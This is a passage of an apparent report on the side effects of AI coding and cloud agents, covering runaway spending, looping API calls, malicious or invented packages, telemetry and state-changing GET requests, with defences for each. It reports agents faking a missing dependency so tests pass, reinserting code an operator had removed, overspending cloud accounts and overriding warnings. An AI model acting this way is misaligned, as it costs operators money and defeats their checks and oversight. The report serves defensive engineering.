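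Across the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Most of the harm still occurred when a rule was repeated to them. A warning after each tool output that named the specific hazard and its consequence worked much better, cutting the rate to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that the models often failed to recognise the danger and would have avoided it if they had. They also suggest that a general rule like the one at PocketOS offers little protection. But only someone who knows about a hazard can write such a warning, and Crane did not know what his token could do.

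Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, that a written instruction is not a real boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action. They report that the PocketOS agent, for example, had instructions not to touch production.

Abdelwahab attributes more of the problem to the agent. He argues that a person knows staging and production are different even when the API treats them the same, and that an agent often does not. Grigorev's case is a counterexample, since he knows Terraform well enough to teach it and still let the command run. An agent may make this mistake more often than an expert would, but a service that erases data immediately is dangerous for both.

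Railway's new 48-hour delay also protects more people than any of the other changes, because it covers every customer, including those who leave tokens in the wrong file. It applies only when a volume is deleted, so it would not start if an agent overwrote every booking with a blank.

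## Runaway spending on paid APIs and cloud resources

A delay on deletions, like the one Railway added, doesn't stop an agent from running up charges by creating servers or databases. Creating one looks safe because it destroys nothing, but the provider charges for it until somebody removes it. Calls to paid services, including other language models, also cost money. An operator who gives an agent a cloud account usually accepts some spending but rarely says how much, so the set *A* of authorised changes usually doesn't specify a spending limit.

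An agent can run up a large bill in three ways. It can choose a resource too big for the job, it can leave a resource running after the job is done, or its code can make paid calls in a loop that doesn't stop. A resource costs its hourly price times the hours until someone deletes it, so even a modest mistake gets expensive if nobody looks for months. A loop usually spends much faster. Its cost is

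*C* = *p* × *r* × *w* × *t*,

where *p* is the price per call, *r* the number of calls per second that each worker makes, *w* the number of workers (copies of the code running at once) and *t* the number of seconds until the loop stops. At $0.02 a call, 5 calls a second and 8 workers, the loop spends $0.80 a second, or $2,880 an hour. If a billing alert arrives after eight hours and someone stops the loop at once, the bill is $23,040.

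The formula assumes a constant price, but calls to a language model often get dearer as a loop goes on. An agent typically sends its whole history with each call, and each pass through the loop makes the history longer. If the first call costs *p* and each later call costs *d* more than the one before, *n* calls cost

*np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2.

If an agent resends its growing history with each call, so that the first call costs $0.02 and each later call costs a tenth of a cent more than the one before, a thousand calls cost $519.50. They would cost $20 if the price stayed at $0.02 per call. Discounts for repeated text would lower the total, and the cost per call stops growing when the history fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in one call.

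### Oversized and forgotten resources

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a development environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent didn't check the size of the dataset, which was only 35 MB, the price tiers, or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, created duplicate web-hosting and storage services, and gave no warning about the cost. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

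Six months of database charges come to $2,250, so nearly all of the bill resulted from one choice of price tier. The delay mattered just as much, because the mistake would have cost about $400 if the developer had found it after a month. The database presumably worked, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers counted only two cases of excessive resource use and two of looping among their 547 confirmed failures. Such accidents may be rare, but the cases came from the issue trackers of coding tools, and a person with a surprise bill may complain to the cloud provider instead.

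Telling the agent about the price does not always help. *AI School Fees* (Khan, 2026) describes building an app on Cosmos DB, an Azure database with a free allowance of 1,000 request units per second (a measure of database work). Khan's project documents called the free tier "non-negotiable". In February 2026 he asked an agent to automate the setup. He wanted one database whose containers shared 400 units, but the agent's script created two databases of ten containers each and reserved 400 units for every container, 8,000 in all. The script put the `--throughput` option on the command that creates a container instead of the command that creates the database. Khan thinks the agent followed the most common pattern in Azure's documentation.

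Khan found the problem 15 days later through a billing alert, moved the data to a cheaper database and removed the code that could create a second one in the cloud. On 3 March the agent put that code back, in a change of more than 3,400 lines that was mostly about fiscal years. Khan's title says that agents burned through his budget twice, but his figures list the second episode only as a risk of extra cost. He then added a check that stops the program with an error if it tries to use any cloud database except the production one. The check is a much stronger barrier than a sentence in a project document, but Khan published his account four days after adding it, too soon to know whether the agent will leave the check alone.

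*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the most extravagant case. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for finding open ports on DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, to scan at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated all the servers and load balancers, much as Terraform duplicated Grigorev's resources when the state file was missing.

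The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS later reduced this to $1,894, and community estimates suggest that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The amounts come from the operator. Members of DN42 deliberately wasted the agent's traffic once they noticed it, which may have increased the bill because AWS charges for outgoing traffic.

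The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." A better agent might well have picked a smaller server, but the account would still have allowed larger ones.

### Loops with no effective limit

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company used an agent to reconcile its accounting ledger. The tool for formatting records failed on a corrupted empty value in one record, and the agent kept trying to correct it. The agent made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000.

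These figures imply at least four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each. One worker in the example above makes calls slightly faster than that, so the rate was unremarkable, but each call cost more than 150 times as much. The calls may have been expensive because each included a growing history. The account is second-hand and does not name the company, so the cause is hard to check.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for loops like this in the source code of 6,549 agent projects written in Python. Every agent contains a loop, so finding one proves nothing. They wanted loops that can keep making costly calls, or keep adding to the history, with nothing certain to end them. This invented example resembles one that they found in a project called LiteRAG:

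```python
plan = None
while plan is None:
    try:
        plan = parse(model.ask(task))    # every attempt is a paid call
    except ParseError:
        pass                             # unreadable answer, so ask again
```

The loop ends when the model returns a plan that the program can parse, which normally takes one or two attempts. But if the model starts using a format that the program can't parse, the loop runs until somebody stops it. A limit of five attempts would prevent this.

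Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it. It first lists the loops, the model and tool calls, the additions to the history and any limits. Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that do the looping once the developer declares which step leads to which. The developer's code may therefore contain no visible loop, so IAL-Scan includes descriptions of how eight common frameworks behave. It combines all this into a graph and finds every cycle, meaning a group of steps from which execution can return to its starting point. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, an inner agent might stop after ten turns, but if an outer loop restarts it until a checker approves the result, the total number of turns has no limit.

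This search produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that looked harmless, and two of the researchers examined the remaining 74. They confirmed 68 faulty loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six were false alarms, in which a limit did exist but in a place the tool had trouble finding, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

The number of loops the tool missed is less certain. The researchers also ran a coding agent and a plain language model on the 264 projects that had candidates, and found seven more faulty loops. IAL-Scan therefore caught at most 68 of 75, or 91%, and probably less, since nobody searched the other 6,285 projects with a second method. The filtering step was also somewhat unstable, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs with the same settings.

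All 68 loops lacked a strong limit on the repeated path. In 17, the code retried a failed step indefinitely, in 16 it continued for as long as the model kept requesting tools, and in 14 several agents talked to each other with no maximum number of turns. Most of the rest were workflows that could return to an earlier step, or messages that restarted the process that produced them. In 26 loops, an exit existed but depended on the model. For example, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responded to an empty answer by adding a message that told the model to give a real one, then asked again. It could repeat this without limit, and each attempt made the history longer.

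Hou and colleagues found faulty loops in only 0.7% of the projects, which is a minimum. They did not run the projects, so the figure doesn't show how often these loops run away in practice or what they cost when they do. The study also looked at programs that developers build around agents, but a script that an agent writes during a task can contain the same fault and may run seconds later without anyone scanning it.

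### Why billing alerts come too late

Billing alerts, which developers often rely on to catch runaway spending, can arrive late because they depend on billing data. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old. AWS Budgets, the service that sends the alerts, uses this data. The example loop would spend $69,120 in 24 hours.

A spend alert limits spending only if somebody reads it and acts on it. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* states that the company's spend alerts do not stop requests. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, gives the example of a warning sent at midnight, after which the service spends hundreds or thousands of dollars more while its owner sleeps.

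Alerts work much better against slow leaks. The unnecessary Azure services cost about $13 a day, so an alert at $50 would have reached the developer within the first week, and a day's delay in sending it would hardly have mattered. But the threshold has to be low. After his first cleanup, Khan set alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of $300 a month, and a leak of $100 a month would not by itself trigger any of them.

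Operators can get a faster warning by watching for new resources instead of costs. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records a request for a new server within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts on requests for large servers and a rule that prevents the agent's account from renting them. That rule would have blocked the 48-processor machines in the DN42 case. The agent might then have rented dozens of small ones, so operators also need to limit the number of servers.

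### Which caps stop spending

With a hard cap, the provider refuses further paid use once spending reaches a set amount. Google Cloud introduced one in July 2026 and AWS in September, but the two caps cover quite different things.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that a spending cap can cover: the Gemini API, Google's agent platform and two services for running code. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Nambi (2026) writes in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Requests in progress still finish, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

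A Google cap would therefore interrupt a loop of Gemini calls, but it would not stop charges for an oversized database. The cap also lifts automatically at the start of the next month, so a loop that is still retrying then can incur charges again.

AWS offers a broader limit, but so far only to some customers. The limit applies to a whole project, and AWS stops all of the project's resources when spending reaches it. The lowest limit is $20, or more if the project already has a lot running. AWS says the limit keeps costs from growing past the chosen amount, but does not state how quickly the limit takes effect during a sudden burst of spending.

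Customers can also turn on earlier controls, which depend on a forecast of when the project will reach its limit. About seven days before that date AWS blocks new resources, about five days before it pauses idle ones, and about four days before it pauses the most expensive ones. To pause an expensive server, AWS terminates it after saving copies of its disks. Pausing a customer's own fine-tuned model that runs on reserved capacity deletes both the capacity and the model, which the customer then has to train again. Once a project has reached its limit, its owner has 90 days to respond before AWS permanently deletes the data. A limit set to contain an agent can therefore destroy valuable models or data.

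Companies that sell access to language models also offer spending caps. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit for an organisation or a project, which the customer has to switch on separately from the alerts. Once spending reaches the limit, requests fail until the next month or until somebody raises it, though spending can go slightly over because enforcement isn't instantaneous. The hard limit seems to be recent, since in the spring of 2026 a participant in the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* was still warning that OpenAI's budget settings should not be relied on as hard caps. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes similar limits for an organisation or a workspace (a subdivision of an account).

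Each of these caps covers spending with only one provider. An agent can stay within its OpenAI cap and still rent servers from AWS, so an agent with keys to several paid services needs a separate cap for each.

### What each limit breaks

Hard caps are one of several ways to limit spending. The others act on different parts of the cost formula, and each can interrupt useful work.

| Limit | What it restricts | What breaks when it triggers |
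|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Total spending in a month | Every program that shares the capped account or project |
| Prepaid balance | Total spending, if automatic refill is off | The same programs, until someone adds money |
| Budget for one key or project | One agent's spending | That agent's task, perhaps halfway through |
| Quota or rate limit | Calls per minute, or the number and size of resources | Large legitimate jobs, which slow down or fail |
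| Retry limit | Attempts at one failed step | A task that one more attempt would have completed |
| Automatic expiry | How long a resource runs | Anything that has come to depend on the resource |

A prepaid balance doesn't limit spending if it refills automatically. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive named Jenkins who wrote code with Claude from his phone. Each time his prepaid balance ran out, his card was charged another $1,000, and he didn't notice until he saw the total.

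Rate limits cap *r* × *w*, the total calls per second from all workers. With a limit of 10 calls a second at $0.02 a call, a loop can spend at most $720 an hour, however many workers it has. This gives people more time to react, but the loop can still run all weekend if no one stops it.

Retry limits can multiply when they are nested. Suppose a library tries each request up to five times, the script calls the library up to five times, and the agent runs the script up to five times. Each limit looks sensible, but together they allow 125 requests. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends combining limits on steps and retries with a cap on tokens at the gateway, the server that all requests to the model pass through. It also recommends a "circuit breaker" for each tool, which blocks further calls after repeated failures. In the $50,000 case, a breaker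 could have stopped the agent from calling the formatting tool again, but the agent would also have needed a step limit to stop it from looking for another fix.

Automatic expiry is the best safeguard against forgotten resources. If the Azure environment had been set to expire after 30 days unless someone renewed it, the mistake would have cost about $400. But expiry deletes the resource on a schedule, so the operator needs a backup that won't be deleted with it, and a warning must first reach someone who knows whether the resource is still in use.

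Reaching an API spending cap doesn't necessarily stop the code. Programs commonly respond to error 429, "too many requests", by waiting and trying again. Anthropic also returns 429 when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap for their usage tier, and retries then fail until access resumes. OpenAI warns that retrying won't restore access after a customer reaches a spending limit. A script that retries after either kind of error can keep running for days on a server that still costs money. If it sends an email before each call to the model, it will keep sending emails, and if it takes a payment each time, it may charge a customer repeatedly unless the payment service recognises the duplicates.

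Caps can also trigger by mistake. In the forum post *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Google customer reported that the company had refused requests for about 15 hours, although the customer had used only ¥9,089 of the ¥20,000 cap. Even when a cap triggers correctly, recovery can take work. *Spend Management*, from the web hosting company Vercel, explains that raising the limit does not restart paused projects and that the owner has to resume each one by hand.

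Willison argues that providers should nevertheless make hard caps the default and let customers opt out. He acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail when they exceed a budget, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He is probably right about experiments and small projects, but less clearly so about a busy online shop, which could lose more than that in a day of refused orders. That risk is much smaller if the cap applies only to the agent, because only the agent's work stops. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's workload, which would let the shop set such a cap.

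## Side effects hidden in libraries, package installs and telemetry

In the cases so far, the agent wrote the harmful request itself or ran a command that sent it. A script can also affect outside systems through code the agent neither wrote nor read. Most scripts use libraries, which other people publish as packages. Python packages come mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. One command downloads a package and its dependencies, which are the other packages it needs.

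Agents rarely add packages when they work on existing software. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents proposed. The agent imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, presumably because the projects already had most of what it needed. An agent that writes a one-off script in an empty sandbox has to install every package it needs.

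Suppose a company asks its agent to sort a folder of customer complaints by topic. The agent installs the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, and writes this:

```python
# in the terminal first: pip install openai-agents
from pathlib import Path
from agents import Agent, Runner

sorter = Agent(name="Sorter", instructions="Name the topic of this complaint.")

for file in Path("complaints").glob("*.txt"):
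    result = Runner.run_sync(sorter, file.read_text())
    print(file.name, result.final_output)
```

A reader can see that the script sends each complaint to a language model, and the company is happy with that. But other people's code can also run when `pip` installs the package, when Python imports it and when the loop uses it.

### During installation

Many Python packages come ready-built, and `pip`, Python's standard installer, just unpacks them. If no ready-built version suits the machine, `pip` downloads the source and builds it, which runs code from the package, often `setup.py`. That code has the same access as the agent, so it can read environment variables and contact any server the sandbox can reach.

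*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) calls this the "install gap", because nothing checks the package between when somebody names it and when its code runs. A developer who types the command at least glances at it before pressing Enter, and may notice a misspelled name. That check is lost when an agent can run commands without approval.

JavaScript packages can include scripts that run before or after installation, for example to compile code for the user's computer. npm used to run them automatically. Since version 12, released in July 2026, it runs only those that the project has approved, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A rival installer, pnpm, made the same change in January 2025, as the blogger Robert found by checking release dates. In a sandbox with an older version of npm, the scripts will still run without approval.

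### On import

When Python imports a file, it runs every statement that is not inside a function. Most libraries only define functions at this point, but a library can also open a connection or start a background task.

The same thing can happen with an agent's own code. The invoice script in the first section ended with a line that called the new function to test it. If the agent saves the whole file and imports it the following Monday, that line runs again and sends a reminder to every customer who still has not paid. The agent then calls the function to get the list it wanted, which sends those customers another reminder. Programmers avoid this by putting test lines under `if __name__ == "__main__":`, which makes Python skip them on import.

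A Python package can run code in programs that never import it. Each time Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in its packages folder and executes any line in them that begins with `import`. Installing a package with such a file therefore causes its code to run in every later Python program.

### During use

Telemetry is usage or error data that software sends to its maker without a separate request from the user. Its contents vary greatly between libraries. The table covers three libraries that an agent might use when working with language models. All three send data by default.

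| Library | What it sends | Where | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A record of each run, including the model's inputs and outputs | OpenAI | Set `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1` |
| TRL, for training models | Its version, the type of model and the hardware | Hugging Face | Set `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Sentry's agent integrations | Timings and token counts, along with prompts, responses and tool results | The developer's Sentry account | Turn off AI inputs and outputs in `dataCollection`; the timings and counts still go |

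TRL's telemetry is close to harmless. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* explains that TRL sends one ping each time a program creates a trainer, the object that runs the training. The ping contains no file names or dataset names, but the server receives the sender's IP address. The maintainers use the data to decide which features to keep, so an agent that creates 50 trainers while fixing a bug slightly skews that data. TRL sends nothing if the environment variable `CI` is set, as it usually is on servers that run automated tests, but an agent's sandbox may not set it. A copy of Hugging Face's code hosted by GeneNetwork shows that a background thread sends the ping, so the script doesn't wait for it.

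Tracing in the Agents SDK is a bigger concern. According to *Tracing*, a page of the SDK's documentation, the SDK keeps a comprehensive record of model responses and tool calls that developers can view on a dashboard. In the example, OpenAI therefore receives every complaint twice, once to name its topic and once as part of a trace. The second copy adds little risk if the company already trusts OpenAI with the text. However, colleagues with dashboard access may now be able to read complaints not meant for them.

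This matters much more if the company runs a model on its own servers to keep complaints in-house. The SDK can use such a model, but OpenAI says that tracing takes its key from the same environment variable as ordinary requests. If that variable contains an OpenAI key, the script can still send the complaints to OpenAI. Organisations whose contract with OpenAI rules out data retention cannot use tracing, so the risk is mainly to companies without such a contract.

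Sentry's *Data Privacy* describes a similar default. Sentry collects error reports and performance data from running software once a developer sets it up. An agent may do this without much thought by copying the setup lines from another of the company's programs into a new script. If the script handles medical records, their contents can end up in a service the company chose for crash reports.

Hugging Face's libraries also download a model the first time a script loads it by name. The download has no effect that matters to the model's owner, but it can fill a disk. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` prevents the download.

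It is debatable whether documented telemetry counts as an unintended effect. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that every component of an agent should keep to its documented behaviour and have no hidden side effects, such as contacting undisclosed servers. All three libraries meet that standard, since their makers describe what they send. But the company with the complaints didn't choose the library, and its agent had no reason to read the page on tracing just to sort complaints. In the notation of the first section, the trace belongs to *E* even if nobody read about it, but it belongs to *A* only if the company would have agreed to it.

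### Invented package names

Language models sometimes name a package that does not exist, usually with a plausible name that is often a blend of two real ones. If an agent tries to install it, the registry returns an error and nothing happens, unless somebody has registered the name. In that case, the command succeeds and runs a stranger's code. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews it first. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, coined the term "slopsquatting" for registering such names maliciously.

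Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented package names at rates from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek V3.2, the open-source model in the group, was no worse than the rest, but none of the five improved on the best model from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%). All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

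An earlier version of Churilov's study gave higher rates, partly because it counted some correct code as wrong. A library's import name can differ from its package name, as in the complaints script, which imports `agents` from a package called `openai-agents`. This difference can also mislead an agent, which might guess the package name from the import line, run `pip install agents` and get whatever is registered under that name instead of OpenAI's library.

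Churilov also checked how many of the invented names later became real packages. Of 2,282 names, 25 did so within about six months, or 1.1%. One of them contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. If a model invents 4.5% of the names it mentions and 1.1% of those now exist, then

0.045 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0005,

so about one mention in 2,000 leads to a package that somebody registered after a model made up its name. This assumes that every invented name is equally common, whereas an attacker would register the ones that models repeat most. The models also still suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

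How often models invent names depends heavily on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found invented names in up to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40% to 73% of prompts designed to elicit them.

These studies measured what models write from memory, but an agent can look a package up. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 programming tasks to agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and counted outdated versions rather than invented names. In Python and JavaScript, where the agents mostly used commands that consult the registry, neither model chose an outdated version in any run that counted. GitHub Actions, a service for automating tests and releases, has no such command, and both models wrote an outdated version in all 30 runs. Agents therefore seem to rely on memory unless their tools look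 packages up for them. The security company TrendAI likewise found that live checks made invented packages less common in coding agents but did not eliminate them.

A program outside the model can enforce the check that a package exists. Sharma and colleagues built one that blocks any change to a project's dependency list if a package on it does not exist. When they told Claude Code to add a made-up package without looking it up, it complied, but the program blocked the change. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers another approach, supplying the model with registry data before it answers. According to Sharma and colleagues, this reduced invented names in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and programming language tested.

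Checking whether a package exists does not catch an invented name once somebody has registered it. Charlie Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes an invented npm package, `react-codeshift`, whose name resembles those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. According to Aikido, the security company that published his account, the name first appeared in a batch of 47 agent instruction files that a language model had written. People copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered it with an empty package, which began to receive a few downloads a day. Aikido attributes these to agents following the instructions, though automated scanners also download new packages.

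### The LiteLLM compromise

Even a correctly named package can contain malicious code. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models in the same way. These versions collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials from the computer and sent them to a remote server. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month at the time, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised.

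As Willison explains, version 1.82.7 did this only when a program imported a particular part of the library. Version 1.82.8 used a `.pth` file, so it needed no import. On a machine with 1.82.8 installed, running the complaints script would have exposed every credential within reach before the script's first line ran, even though the script never mentions LiteLLM.

The LiteLLM versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times when PyPI removed them from circulation, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with around 1,700 a minute for LiteLLM normally. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version available. Not every download represents a separate victim, because one automated system can download the same package many times a day.

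The malware in LiteLLM was discovered partly by luck. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, a plugin running inside the coding tool Cursor installed LiteLLM as one of its dependencies. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which drew attention to it. A developer who had reviewed the installation by hand would probably have approved it, because they wanted the plugin and LiteLLM was a respected library from the official registry. The quick check that developers lose when agents install packages gives some protection against misspelled names, but almost none against malware in a trusted library.

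An unattended install can therefore let attackers steal every credential on the machine, and the harm can spread to outsiders. PyPI warns that attackers use stolen publishing tokens to put malware into further packages. If an agent's sandbox holds a token for publishing the operator's library, attackers may use it to send malware to that library's users.

### What the defences cost and miss

A lock file protects against unexpected new versions by listing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, with a checksum that changes if the package's contents change. When the software company Comet audited its own projects after the LiteLLM attack, those with lock files had been completely protected. Pinning a version by hand is weaker, because the pinned package may still install the newest release of another package. But a lock file has no entry for a package that the agent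 is adding for the first time, and a one-off script usually has no lock file.

Locked versions also miss later security fixes, and agents often choose an old version to begin with. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that 2.46% of agents' dependency changes introduced a version with a known vulnerability, a higher rate than for people. Across all their changes, the agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924. For 36.8% of the vulnerable versions they chose, the fix required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code. The figure for people was 12.9%.

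Disabling install scripts breaks few packages, since most don't need them. Packages that compile code may fail until someone approves their scripts, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) notes that npm now blocks automatic compilation even when a package has no explicit install script. An agent that hits this failure can run the approval command itself, much as an agent stopped by Prisma's data-loss warning could add the override option. The setting also doesn't affect code that runs on import or during use, so a similar setting for Python would not have stopped either version of LiteLLM. Malicious releases have continued to appear on npm since version 12 came out. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports ten malicious versions of one popular package on 28 August 2026.

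An operator can go further and run an internal mirror, a private registry that holds only packages its staff have approved. If an agent then tries to install a package whose name it invented, the install fails even if a stranger has registered that name publicly. Staff have to spend time reviewing packages, though, and an agent that can't get a package may fake it instead of stopping. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) set agents to work on software that needed an unobtainable package, for example one on a company server they could not reach. With one existing agent system, the agent wrote a fake replacement in all 16 runs so that the tests passed. An explicit rule against this reduced the figure to 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system that Matter built, the agent had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, and it faked the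 package in none of 16 runs. Matter's tasks were impossible by design, whereas a mirror will often hold a suitable alternative, but an operator who restricts packages should still give the agent a way to request a missing one.

For agents that install packages freely, a waiting period gives the most protection for the effort of these defences. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as three days, which gives others time to find malware in it. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, while npm and `pip` offer the setting but leave it off by default. A waiting period covers packages that nobody has listed in advance, but it doesn't help with malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the wait, or with an invented package name that an attacker registered a month before the install.

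The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and npm now warns users when the wait blocks a fix. Waiting also relies on other people, since somebody has to install or inspect a new release before anyone can report it. Security researchers lessen this problem by regularly scanning new uploads to PyPI. A few days after the LiteLLM attack, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of another library, Telnyx, 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

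The wait conflicts with the program that Sharma and colleagues built, which rejects outdated versions as well as invented packages. As intended, over 90% of the runs that began with an outdated version ended with the latest one. But for two and a half hours on 24 March, the latest LiteLLM release was malicious, and a program that requires the newest release would have rejected a safe older version and recommended the malicious one. A better rule would require the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

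Telemetry needs a separate defence because it comes from software that works as its makers intended. The operator can disable it by setting variables in the base image, the template for each new sandbox. This takes a few minutes, but the operator loses some debugging information, mainly the traces. Each library also has its own switch, and an image prepared in advance cannot include the switch for a library that the agent discovers later. Sentry's setting for prompts and responses belongs in the program's own code, so the agent has to know about it.

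An operator can also remove these switches by accident. Under the stricter Codex setting described in the first section, the agent's commands receive only the variables that the operator lists. An operator who adopts it to protect a billing key will turn telemetry back on unless `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY` is on the list. A network rule that refuses unlisted addresses would still block the pings, but it can't block OpenAI's traces without also blocking ordinary model requests if both go to the same address.

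## Why it is hard to tell a read-only call from one that changes something

A filter that let agents read and blocked everything else would have prevented many of the accidents so far. It would have let the agent list the overdue invoices but not send the reminders, and in Philadelphia it would have let the model see the police page but not submit the tip. Such a filter has to decide whether each call is read-only, meaning that it returns information and changes nothing the owner or user cares about, or state-changing, meaning that it creates, alters, deletes, sends or buys something. Protocols, names and labels all give clues, but each is sometimes wrong.

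### The web's own rule

Every request on the web starts with a method, a word such as GET or POST that states what the request is for. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard (also known as RFC 9110), call a method "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. They call a method "idempotent" if several identical requests should have the same effect as one. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list, records both properties for every method. These are the four that agents use most:

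| Method | Usual purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page or a record | Yes | Yes |
| POST | Submit a form, an order or other data | No | No |
| PUT | Replace a record | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove a record | No | Yes |

An idempotent request has the same effect on the server whether it is sent once or several times, but that effect can still be harmful, such as deleting a customer's record. Idempotence matters when a connection fails before the reply arrives, because the script then has no confirmation that the server acted. Repeating a DELETE won't make things worse, but repeating a POST might place a second order.

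Both definitions describe what a server should do, but the protocol does not enforce them. A programmer can write a server that deletes a file when it receives a GET request. The standard makes site owners responsible for preventing this, but it allows effects that the client did not ask for. For example, http.dev's *HTTP Methods* notes that GET still counts as safe when a server logs every request.

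Some companies turn the convention into a requirement for their own programmers. Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods*, a guide to designing APIs, requires every implementation to have the properties in the table. An operator whose agent uses such an API still can't check from outside whether the programmers complied.

### GET requests that write

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. It fetched them with GET, the HTTP method for reading. But many web applications had a "delete" link next to each item, and following a link sends a GET request. The accelerator worked in the browsers of people who had already logged in, so the applications accepted its requests, and users lost pages they had never chosen to delete. Some applications had a confirmation pop-up, but it never appeared because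 the accelerator requested the link's address directly.

People lost their pages even though Google had followed the standard, because the applications' developers had not. An agent that explores a website by opening every link behaves much like the accelerator, but it can read the word "delete" if its script collects the text of each link as well as the address.

Unsubscribe links cause a similar problem. Spam filters open links to check them for malware, and if a single GET is enough to unsubscribe, the filter removes people from mailing lists they wanted to stay on. A 2017 standard for one-click unsubscribing therefore requires mail programs to send a POST instead. Links in the body of a message may still unsubscribe the reader with a GET, so an agent that opens every link in a week's newsletters to summarise them could cancel some of the subscriptions.

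A GET request can also use something up. Many websites email people a login link that works only once, so a script that opens the link to check whether it is valid may leave the user unable to log in with it.

URL shorteners are perhaps the purest case, because creating a record is all they do. A shortener takes a long web address and returns a short one that leads to the same page. Many of them accept the request as a GET:

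```python
# invented service
reply = requests.get("https://short.example/new", params={"url": long_address})
```

In a script, a call to a link shortener looks like a lookup that returns a line of text, but it also adds an entry to the service's database. An agent can easily make this kind of change with mcp.directory's *Shorten*, a ready-made skill that it can install and call without an account or key. The links the skill creates are permanent, and its name is misleading because "shorten" sounds like a calculation on a piece of text.

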